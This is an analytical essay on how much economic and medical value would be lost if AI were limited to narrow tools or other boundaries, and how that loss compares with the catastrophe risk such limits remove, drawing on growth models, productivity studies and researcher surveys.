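A company that upgrades a shared model can also improve every product built on it within days. Narrow tools share less, but they do share chips and training methods. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, later helped improve AlphaFold, a narrow tool. A shared model can also spread problems. An upgrade that makes it better at programming might make it worse at sorting insurance claims, and any security flaw reaches every product at once.

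The transfer of knowledge between fields would be the hardest thing for narrow tools to replace. It seems to have helped both the broadly trained robot models and Claude's search for security flaws. But some transfer is possible within a narrow tool. Google's flood model applies what it learns from one river to another, and training on unrelated material such as poetry probably wouldn't have improved it much. Transfer from distant fields seems to matter most for problems that could involve almost anything, like that of the hospital patient who drank hand sanitizer.

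### Which tasks language models could speed up

Eloundou and colleagues tried to measure how much work language models could affect, using the US government's database of 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. If the model couldn't do this alone, they judged whether it could with software built on top of it, such as a program for searching legal documents.

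| Share of tasks a model could speed up | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the model alone | 15% | 14% |
| With the model or added software | 47% | 56% |

The difference is even larger for whole jobs. According to the version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science*, a model with a simple interface could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. With added software, it could do so in just over 46% of jobs.

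So most of the potential depends on products that people build around the model. Many of those products would do only one kind of work, but they would still run on a general-purpose model, so a narrow-only boundary would exclude them.

The study doesn't show how much value would be lost through that exclusion, because the raters didn't judge whether a narrow tool could speed up the same tasks. A narrow tool obviously could in some cases, such as making reservations, which existing technology can already automate. The human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about such tasks. Earlier measures of exposure to automation and machine learning, together with wages, also explain 60–72% of the variation in the new scores. Language models therefore seem likely to help in many of the same jobs as older technology, although not necessarily with the same tasks.

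Human raters and GPT-4 produced similar totals in the first row of the table, but they often disagreed about individual tasks. They agreed on 81% of tasks about whether the model alone would be enough, but because both answered "no" about 85% of the time, random answers in the same proportions would have agreed on about 75%. Their agreement was much further above chance when they included added software, at 82% of tasks compared with about 50% by chance. Most of the human raters had no experience of the jobs they were judging, and most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

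In March 2026, Anthropic compared the ratings with how people used Claude. The ratings were evidently a good guide to what people would try. Tasks that a model could speed up on its own made up 68% of use, although they are about 15% of all tasks. Tasks that needed added software made up about 29%, and tasks the raters had considered out of reach made up 3%.

Claude's usage data support the claim that a language model is unlike a motor, since people get a lot of use out of it without a specialized product. But the data don't cover people who rely on narrow tools, and frequent use doesn't necessarily mean high value.

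The comparison doesn't show that models can do everything the raters thought possible, either. The raters had marked authorizing drug refills as something a model could speed up on its own, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. In computing and mathematical jobs, the theoretical score was 94%, while Claude covered only 33% of tasks. Part of this gap exists because Anthropic left out competitors' products and gave half weight to tasks people did together with Claude.

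### Why the benefits arrive late

General-purpose technologies have often taken decades to pay off. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* presents a model in which productivity grows slowly or falls while companies invest in what they need to use the technology. Growth speeds up only when enough of these investments are in place.

Electrification may have followed this pattern. A factory owner gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one electric motor. To gain more, owners had to give each machine its own motor, then rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work, as Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains. The economic historian Paul David linked these motors to a five-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s, according to the blog post *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. By then, central power stations had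 existed for about 40 years.

Official statistics can make the delay look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that these statistics miss much of what companies invest in a new technology, such as redesigning procedures. Suppose 100 workers each make one unit of a product a year. Their company has ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI, so output falls to 90. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, which looks like a J on a graph. If statisticians had counted the new procedures as worth ten units, they would have recorded no change in the first year and a 15% rise in the second.

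Allowing for such investments in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) found that the effects of AI were still "small but growing". But the theory doesn't show that AI will pay off, because disappointing productivity figures could mean either that the economy is at the low point of a J-curve or that companies are wasting their money.

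A narrow tool may deliver value sooner if it fits into an existing process. Swedish clinics could add software to mammogram reading without reorganizing the rest of the hospital. Larger gains may require companies to redesign whole processes, and a general-purpose model could help by handling odd jobs that no narrow tool covers. But a redesigned process can also consist of single-purpose machines with people moving the work between them, as it did in electrified factories.

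### If adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread at a similarly gradual pace. They describe four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with language models, an AI code editor, and individuals who use AI to create simple apps.

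Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first doesn't necessarily speed up the others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan clarify that they would expect slow effects even if AI kept improving rapidly. They note that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

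Slow adoption would reduce the value lost to a narrow-only boundary in the early years, but it wouldn't always raise the narrow share. Suppose narrow tools could eventually provide 100 units of value a year and general-purpose AI could add another 100. If organizations have achieved 50% of the narrow value and 10% of the general-purpose value after five years, the narrow share is 50 out of 60, or 83%. The share falls to 50% once they have fully adopted both. If they have achieved only 10% of each after five years, the share is already 50%, although the loss is still 10 units a year.

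Kapoor and Narayanan intend their argument to apply to every kind of AI, so narrow tools face the same obstacles, perhaps more often. A company that wants 50 narrow tools has to choose, buy and test each one, and its staff have to learn 50 products, whereas they can start using a chatbot by typing a question. The chatbot's advantage is greatest in ordinary office work, because a hospital would still need to test a general-purpose model separately for each serious use.

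General agents might speed up adoption by doing much of the reorganization themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many of the limits are outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. An agent can rewrite a hospital's software overnight, but it can't give itself legal permission or make the regulator meet sooner. They also point out that in 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, though agents can do more of this work now.

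Neither author concludes that governments should allow only narrow tools. They think people can keep control of advanced AI without a scientific breakthrough. In a May 2026 post, they argued against "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies may release, partly because these would deprive the public of useful tools to stop a few criminals. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

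The same post makes a point that someone more worried about AI could use against its position. Hospitals and factories have to reorganize before they benefit much from a new model, but attackers can use one without reorganizing. Some of the harm could therefore arrive years before most of the benefits. If so, a temporary restriction would give up less than the model's eventual value suggests.

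## Economic growth: research tools or broad automation

Supporters and critics of narrow tools both tend to expect AI's greatest benefits to come from science. Aguirre wants better tools for researchers, while Amodei wants a virtual biologist. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to add more to the economy by doing ordinary work, such as selling houses or running IT systems, than by doing research and development (R&D). If they are right, narrow tools could deliver most of the cures people hope for but not most of the economic growth.

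### How much growth comes from research

American labor productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an economy produces with a given amount of labor and equipment, grew by about 0.8% a year.

Erdil and Barnett cite an official estimate that privately funded R&D added 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and they add another 0.2 points for public research. Together, these make up 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points of annual growth in labor productivity, or about 20%. They credit much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

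Spending shows a similar pattern. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on R&D, while the country invests about $5 trillion in buildings and equipment. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary work, which the economy spends the most on, would produce the most economic value.

They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through the 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too, so companies would already be using it elsewhere.

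The labels are guesses, but the point would hold even if a few of them were wrong. It also holds despite the mathematical results of 2026, because mathematics, unlike medical science, is almost entirely abstract reasoning.

### What the 20% leaves out

The 20% figure probably understates the value of research. When a company replaces its typewriters with computers, statisticians record an investment in equipment, but the company could buy computers only because somebody had invented them. In standard growth theory, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises labor productivity by about 1.7%, because companies buy more equipment when equipment becomes more productive. On that basis, R&D contributed about 0.7 points a year, or 35% of the total. Some of the knowledge that spread between companies also began as research.

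Erdil and Barnett reply that labor would matter more even if R&D were responsible for all TFP growth. They calculate that a 1% increase in research spending would then raise output by about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labor.

Research could contribute more to growth than it has in the past. If AI doubled the contribution of R&D from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, labor productivity would grow by 2.3% a year instead of 1.9%, and after 20 years workers would be about 8% more productive than they would otherwise be. A tenfold increase, which Amodei hopes for in biology, would raise growth to 5.5% a year if it happened in every field. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth. They deny only that it would be the most valuable use of the technology.

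GDP is also a poor measure of medical research, as the earlier example of a $200 pill showed. Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will speed up medical progress mainly by automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. They give much less evidence for this than for their claim about the economy. Someone who cares mostly about curing diseases could accept their figures and still prefer research tools.

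The objection that would change their conclusion most is that AI might speed up its own development. AI systems that are better at research could build better AI, which would then do more research. AI research needs no tissue samples, faces little regulation, and is the field that AI companies know best, so they might automate it before ordinary office work.

Erdil and Barnett think this loop would probably stall because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. They point out that if computing power and researchers substitute for each other as poorly as equipment and labor do in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. But they admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. Their objection does little to support the case for narrow tools, because an AI system that runs its own research program is a general agent, which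 is exactly what people who fear losing control want to prevent.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving in that share. For example, if AI affected a tenth of the economy and cut costs there by 20%, productivity would rise by 2%.

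Acemoglu starts from the exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues, which implies that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy's tasks. He estimates that this would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year, which implies an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks.

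The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where companies have to pay to fit a system to each task. It may therefore be a reasonable guess for narrow tools but too low for a chatbot that companies can use for a new task at almost no extra cost. If companies used AI for all the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.9%, or 5.7% if the average saving also doubled.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also questions these inputs, but it mainly objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels. The formula counts savings on work that people already do, so it excludes drugs and products that don't exist yet. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's two factors but measures exposure by job, counting a job if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

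Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high because the early evidence on savings comes from easy-to-learn tasks where success is clear. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. This matches the specification premise, except that Acemoglu expects such work to be difficult for general-purpose models too.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Acemoglu's formula works well for small changes. For large ones, the gain also depends on how much the automated tasks rely on those that aren't automated. In the earlier drug example, even instant discovery left seven years of testing and approval.

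A simple model applies the same reasoning to an economy with many equally important tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, tasks replace each other poorly, and total output *Y* depends on the output *y* of each task as follows:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (the average of 1/*y* over all tasks)

Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so *Y* is also 1. AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free and their output unlimited. For those tasks 1/*y* falls to zero, so the average of 1/*y* across all tasks falls to 1 − *s* and *Y* rises to 1/(1 − *s*).

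This assumes that workers whose tasks became free do nothing else. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers and produces 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. The average of 1/*y* is then (1 − *s*)², and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*)².

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
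| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These are upper limits, because real tasks always take some labor, but large productivity gains can come close to them. If AI made workers ten times as productive at half their tasks and they stayed in their current jobs, output would rise to 1.8 times its original level, compared with 2 times if those tasks took no labor. Improving an already excellent tool therefore adds little compared with what automating another task can add.

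Automating the last tasks raises output the most, because only they still limit output and a growing number of workers are available to do them. When workers can move to the remaining tasks, automating the first half of the tasks raises output from 1 to 4. Going from 90% to 99% automated raises it from 100 to 10,000.

This reduces the narrow share in the long run. Suppose that narrow tools have freed 5% of tasks and general agents 10%. The narrow share is then about 46%. If those figures later rise to 50% and 90%, narrow tools still handle more than half of the tasks that AI can do, but they provide only 3 of the 99 units of extra output, or 3%. Narrow tools could therefore look like a good substitute for general agents for years and then fall far behind.

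The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) calibrate a much richer version of this model to American data since the 1950s. They call the slow tasks "weak links". In a talk summarized by Princeton (2026), they estimated that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%. The simple model gives the same answer for a sector that makes up 2% of the economy, since 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth won't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

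*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to this assumption. In a forecast by Jones and Tonetti, output is only 4% higher by 2040, while many people at AI companies expect enormous changes within years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. People sometimes remove a bottleneck instead of speeding it up, as banks did when customers no longer needed to visit a branch. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because the blogger expects AI to be more general.

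The elasticity is also uncertain. Some estimates are above 1. At those values, plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones, so output has no upper limit even if some tasks stay slow.

### Bottlenecks in software and science

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has already greatly sped up some stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately.

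The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Developers who adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, which are recorded sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

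The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, such as reviewing code, which makes that human work a severe bottleneck. In the simple model, freeing half the tasks at that elasticity would raise output by only 26% if workers did not switch tasks, instead of doubling it.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be low quality, or users may need time to find them.

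The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it just as they started a big project. The researchers checked for this by comparing trends before adoption and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure software quality directly, and the study misses most software that companies write for their own use.

Scientists report a similar problem. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Running experiments and checking what AI produces increasingly limit their work.

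These are scientists' own impressions, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. But records of scientists' chatbot use are consistent with the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up more than half of the scientific messages that the average scientist in their sample sent to ChatGPT. A chatbot can speed up writing about an experiment much more than it can speed up lab work such as growing cells.

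Codreanu and colleagues also examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialized models. Scientists used Gemini mostly for coding, analysis and writing, and specialized models for making predictions and generating data. The researchers describe the two as complements, which means that each makes the other more valuable. If so, allowing only narrow tools would remove the chatbots and also make the remaining tools less useful, because scientists would have less help preparing data and interpreting predictions. But the small overlap in uses doesn't prove that the two are complements, because tools with different uses don't necessarily make each other more valuable.

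### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute published a more detailed model in September 2026. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change by the start of 2030, but they don't say how likely each one is.

Korinek and colleagues begin their productivity calculation with the same multiplication as Acemoglu, so the two sets of inputs can be compared. They measure savings on a logarithmic scale, on which halving a cost counts as a 69% saving.

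| | Acemoglu (over ten years) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 20% | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on that work | 14% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Approximate rise in TFP | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
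| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect a slightly larger share of the economy than in the substantial scenario. His estimate is much lower because he expects companies to use AI for less of the work it could affect, and to save less when they do. GDP rises by more than total factor productivity (TFP) in the scenarios because companies also invest more. In the substantial scenario, the economy has 14% more capital than it would without AI.

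The model uses an elasticity of 0.5 and limits AI to cognitive work, so it leaves out any rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Research contributes very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. A lasting research boost of the same size would eventually make it about 10% larger, but that would take decades. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view of the next few years, but partly because the model assumes that AI raises research spending only in proportion to GDP and that the extra research never leads to better AI. Korinek and colleagues say their innovation figures are probably a lower bound.

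The extreme scenario also shows that economic growth may not benefit everyone. Total income from work is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. A boundary that prevented this scenario would give up a great deal of output, but many office workers would be better off with it unless the government shared out the gains from automation.

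### Growth under each boundary

None of these economists modeled the boundaries, so their results can give only a rough idea of how much growth would be lost under each. The modest scenario seems closest to a narrow-only boundary. In that scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's work, and narrow tools could plausibly do that much through factory machines, driving, forecasting and research software. Growth would then stay below 2.5% a year for the rest of the decade. Better research tools might add more later, but slowly.

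A no-agents boundary could allow a lot more growth. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a given cost saving raises TFP by the same amount whether AI does a task alone or helps a person do it. Keeping people involved therefore reduces the TFP gain only if it makes the savings smaller, as it evidently does in programming. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised releases by about 10% and interactive agents by another 20%, which leaves little of the gain to agents that work alone. A ban on both kinds of agent would have eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in releases, although some developers would have used a chatbot instead.

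Supervision would also limit total growth. If people had to spend a tenth of each task's original working time checking it, AI could raise output at most tenfold. Even an economy growing as fast as in the extreme scenario would take about 15 years to reach that limit.

A no-AGI boundary would allow the substantial scenario. It might also allow the extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, depending on where the threshold for AGI is. The boundary would limit growth later, when only the hardest tasks remained and automating them would raise output the most. In one of the long-run scenarios that Princeton summarizes, AI automates every task and income, in theory, becomes infinite in about two centuries. In another, people keep some tasks permanently and growth slows. A permanent ban on AGI would probably lead to something like the slower path, while a 20-year ban would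 only postpone the faster one.

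## Weighing lost benefits against the risk removed

If narrow tools could deliver only half of AI's benefits, giving up the other half might still be sensible to prevent a catastrophe. This is the idea behind the delay premise. A short calculation shows how large the risk has to be to justify that loss.

### The break-even condition

Let *V* be the benefit of unrestricted AI if all goes well, and *L* the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both compared with a world that has no advanced AI. Let *s* be the narrow share and *p* the probability of catastrophe. On average, unrestricted AI is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. If a restriction removes all of the risk, restricted AI is worth *sV*. Restricting is therefore better when

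*p* > (1 − *s*)*V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

The table shows this break-even risk for different values of *L* and *s*.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Narrow share 80% | Narrow share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of the benefit | 18% | 45% |
| Equal to the benefit | 10% | 25% |
| 9 times the benefit | 2% | 5% |
| 99 times the benefit | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Two people who agree about the narrow share can therefore disagree a hundredfold about how much risk would justify a restriction. The rows near the bottom of the table apply to someone who expects AI to make a good life somewhat better, and those near the top apply to someone who expects it to let people live for centuries.

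The benefits and risks of an AI system probably both increase with its capability, because a system too weak to transform medicine is probably also too weak to overpower humanity. Weighing the modest benefits of a weak system against the dangers of a very powerful one, or the reverse, would be inconsistent.

### Dangers that remain

Someone who wants to make a new pathogen needs a model that is good at biology, but it doesn't have to be good at everything. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes this point about biological weapons and cyberattacks, though it accepts that losing control of AI is a danger specific to AGI. The article gives no probabilities, and some of its examples of harm involve general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

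In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre worries about the same kind of misuse, especially when developers release a model for anyone to modify, since users can then usually remove its safeguards. He also expects tools to worsen scams, manipulation and job losses. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people can manage such tools.

If a probability *q* of catastrophe remains under the restriction, *p* must be the reduction in risk, and the break-even value becomes (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*V* ÷ (*V* + *L*). Suppose *V* equals *L*, the narrow share is 80%, and unrestricted AI has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. A restriction that removed all of that risk would be worthwhile, because 12% is above the break-even value of 10%. If narrow tools still carried a 4% risk, the restriction would remove only 8 percentage points, which is below the new break-even value of 9.6%, and it would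 no longer be worthwhile.

A narrow-only boundary also has to be better than both milder boundaries and no boundary. In the invented example below, the benefit of unrestricted AI is set at 100, and the last three columns show what each policy is worth on average.

| | Share of benefits | Risk | Loss of 100 | Loss of 900 | Loss of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary | 100% | 10% | 80 | 0 | −900 |
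| No-AGI | 90% | 3% | 84 | 60 | −210 |
| No-agents | 70% | 2% | 67 | 51 | −129 |
| Narrow-only | 50% | 1% | 49 | 41 | −50 |

When the loss is 900, the narrow-only boundary is better than no boundary, but the no-AGI boundary is better than both. Narrow-only becomes the best of the four when the loss exceeds about 1,900. When the loss is 9,900, every row is negative, so people would do better without any advanced AI, including narrow tools.

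### Faster growth and longer lives

How much risk people should accept for faster growth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with an AI system that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

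If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, an assumption economists call log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would have a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists think extra consumption loses value faster than this. They measure how fast it loses value with a number called gamma, which is 1 for log utility. At a gamma of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

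The reason is that well-being has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on figures American policymakers use. With a gamma of 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Infinite wealth would add 1 and extinction would take away 6, so the break-even risk is one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. After discounting, it provides half the possible gain, which halves the break-even risk to 7%.

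Longer lives change the result far more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Gamma of 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Gamma of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

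In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling doesn't limit this gain, because an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

Jones compares AI with no AI, but the same formula can compare unrestricted AI with narrow tools. At a gamma of 2, if narrow tools raised growth from 2% to 4%, the highest risk worth taking to reach 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%. If narrow tools could halve the death rate, unrestricted AI would add only faster growth, and the highest risk worth taking for it would fall from 29% to about 4%. So in this model the case for restriction depends mostly on whether narrow tools can deliver the medical benefits, and much less on whether they can deliver the economic ones.

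The trade-off can also be put in dollars. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. At that value, a restriction that removed a 1% risk and cost each American $4,000 a year would be worth keeping for up to 25 years, even if we gave no weight to future generations. This assumes the restriction didn't also cause deaths by delaying cures.

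### The people who die waiting

Aguirre argues for waiting because people could still build AGI after waiting too long, but they couldn't undo an extinction caused by building it too soon. He adds that new cures would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

He expects that almost everyone would still benefit after a delay, but that depends on how long the delay is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The benefits would come too late for 1.5% of the people now alive if they were delayed by two years, and for more than a fifth if they were delayed by 30.

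Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

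These limits are of little use in judging a temporary restriction, because waiting can make the launch safer. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore also calculates the best delay. Assuming safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

The eight-month figure depends heavily on a simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% die every year, starting immediately. The real death rate is about 0.75% a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. With that rate in the same formula, the best delay is about 11 years instead of eight months. It would be slightly shorter if the formula included the rise in death rates as people age. But with a starting risk of 5%, launching immediately would still be best.

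Success in medicine would also reduce the number of people who die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom imagines a treatment, developed without AGI, that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for AGI would then involve as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would today. He doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, partly because clinical trials take time. But if narrow tools did produce one, they would strengthen the case for restricting AI to narrow tools.

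No single launch date can suit everyone, because an 80-year-old with heart disease has much more to lose from a ten-year delay than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason to accept risk in exchange for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

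Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong feared that people would quote the paper to support acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse, as his overall view, considering only existing people, but thinks it is worth working out what that view implies.

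### Future people and permanent bans

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he counted future people. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that every year without advanced technology wastes resources that could have supported vast numbers of lives. But extinction would waste all the resources that remain. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Someone who wants to maximize the total well-being of everyone who will ever live should therefore care far more about safety than speed.

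That conclusion assumes the delay will end. Suppose AI's benefits would last a million years and a catastrophe would do as much harm as those benefits would do good. A 20-year restriction gives up 0.002% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it removes more than a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe. A permanent restriction with a narrow share of 50% has to remove a 25% risk, the same as if only present people counted, because counting future people multiplies both the benefits and the loss.

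A restriction meant to be temporary might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that each new generation of leaders could find its own reasons to postpone the launch. If a 20-year restriction has a one-in-five chance of lasting forever, it gives up about 10% of the benefits on average, and the break-even risk in the same example rises from 0.001% to 5%.

Jones finds a similar effect. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight makes people less willing to risk extinction. If AI halves the death rate and people barely discount the future, they should accept an extinction risk of more than 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But people in his model either adopt the AI at once or never get those longer lives. If the same gains in lifespan could arrive a century later, most of the reason to take such a risk would disappear. Houlden (2024) extended *The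 AI Dilemma* to allow for pauses. The results first published contained a coding error, and after it was corrected, pausing was best in some cases.

Delaying AGI is risky even for someone who cares only about the distant future, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk from AI. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and AGI would eliminate them. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile while that risk is 5%, because a year's research removes half a percentage point. Once the risk falls to 1%, another year removes only 0.1 points, which just equals the risk from waiting, so there is no longer any reason to wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for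 humanity.

A temporary restriction also has to make AGI safer by the time it ends. If AGI would carry a 10% risk now and a 9% risk in 20 years, the restriction removes only one percentage point of risk. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after AGI exists but before companies deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the real system. He therefore prefers to move quickly towards AGI and pause briefly before wide deployment. A narrow-only boundary would stop development much earlier and leave researchers without the systems they most need to study. But Bostrom's plan requires companies and governments to pause just when the rewards for continuing are greatest, and rivalry between states would make that especially hard. He notes that the leading developers are only months apart.

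### How large the risk is

The largest survey on the question, run by AI Impacts in 2023, included 2,778 AI researchers. One version of a survey question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all four versions of the question gave similar results, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

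This one survey can support opposite policies, depending on whether the median or the mean is used. If the harm from a catastrophe would equal the value of AI's benefits, and narrow tools could deliver 80% of those benefits, the break-even risk is 10%. The survey's median risk estimate is below that, and its mean is above it. If every researcher's opinion deserves equal weight, the mean is better for this calculation because the median ignores how high the highest answers are. But a small group of very worried researchers can then determine the result.

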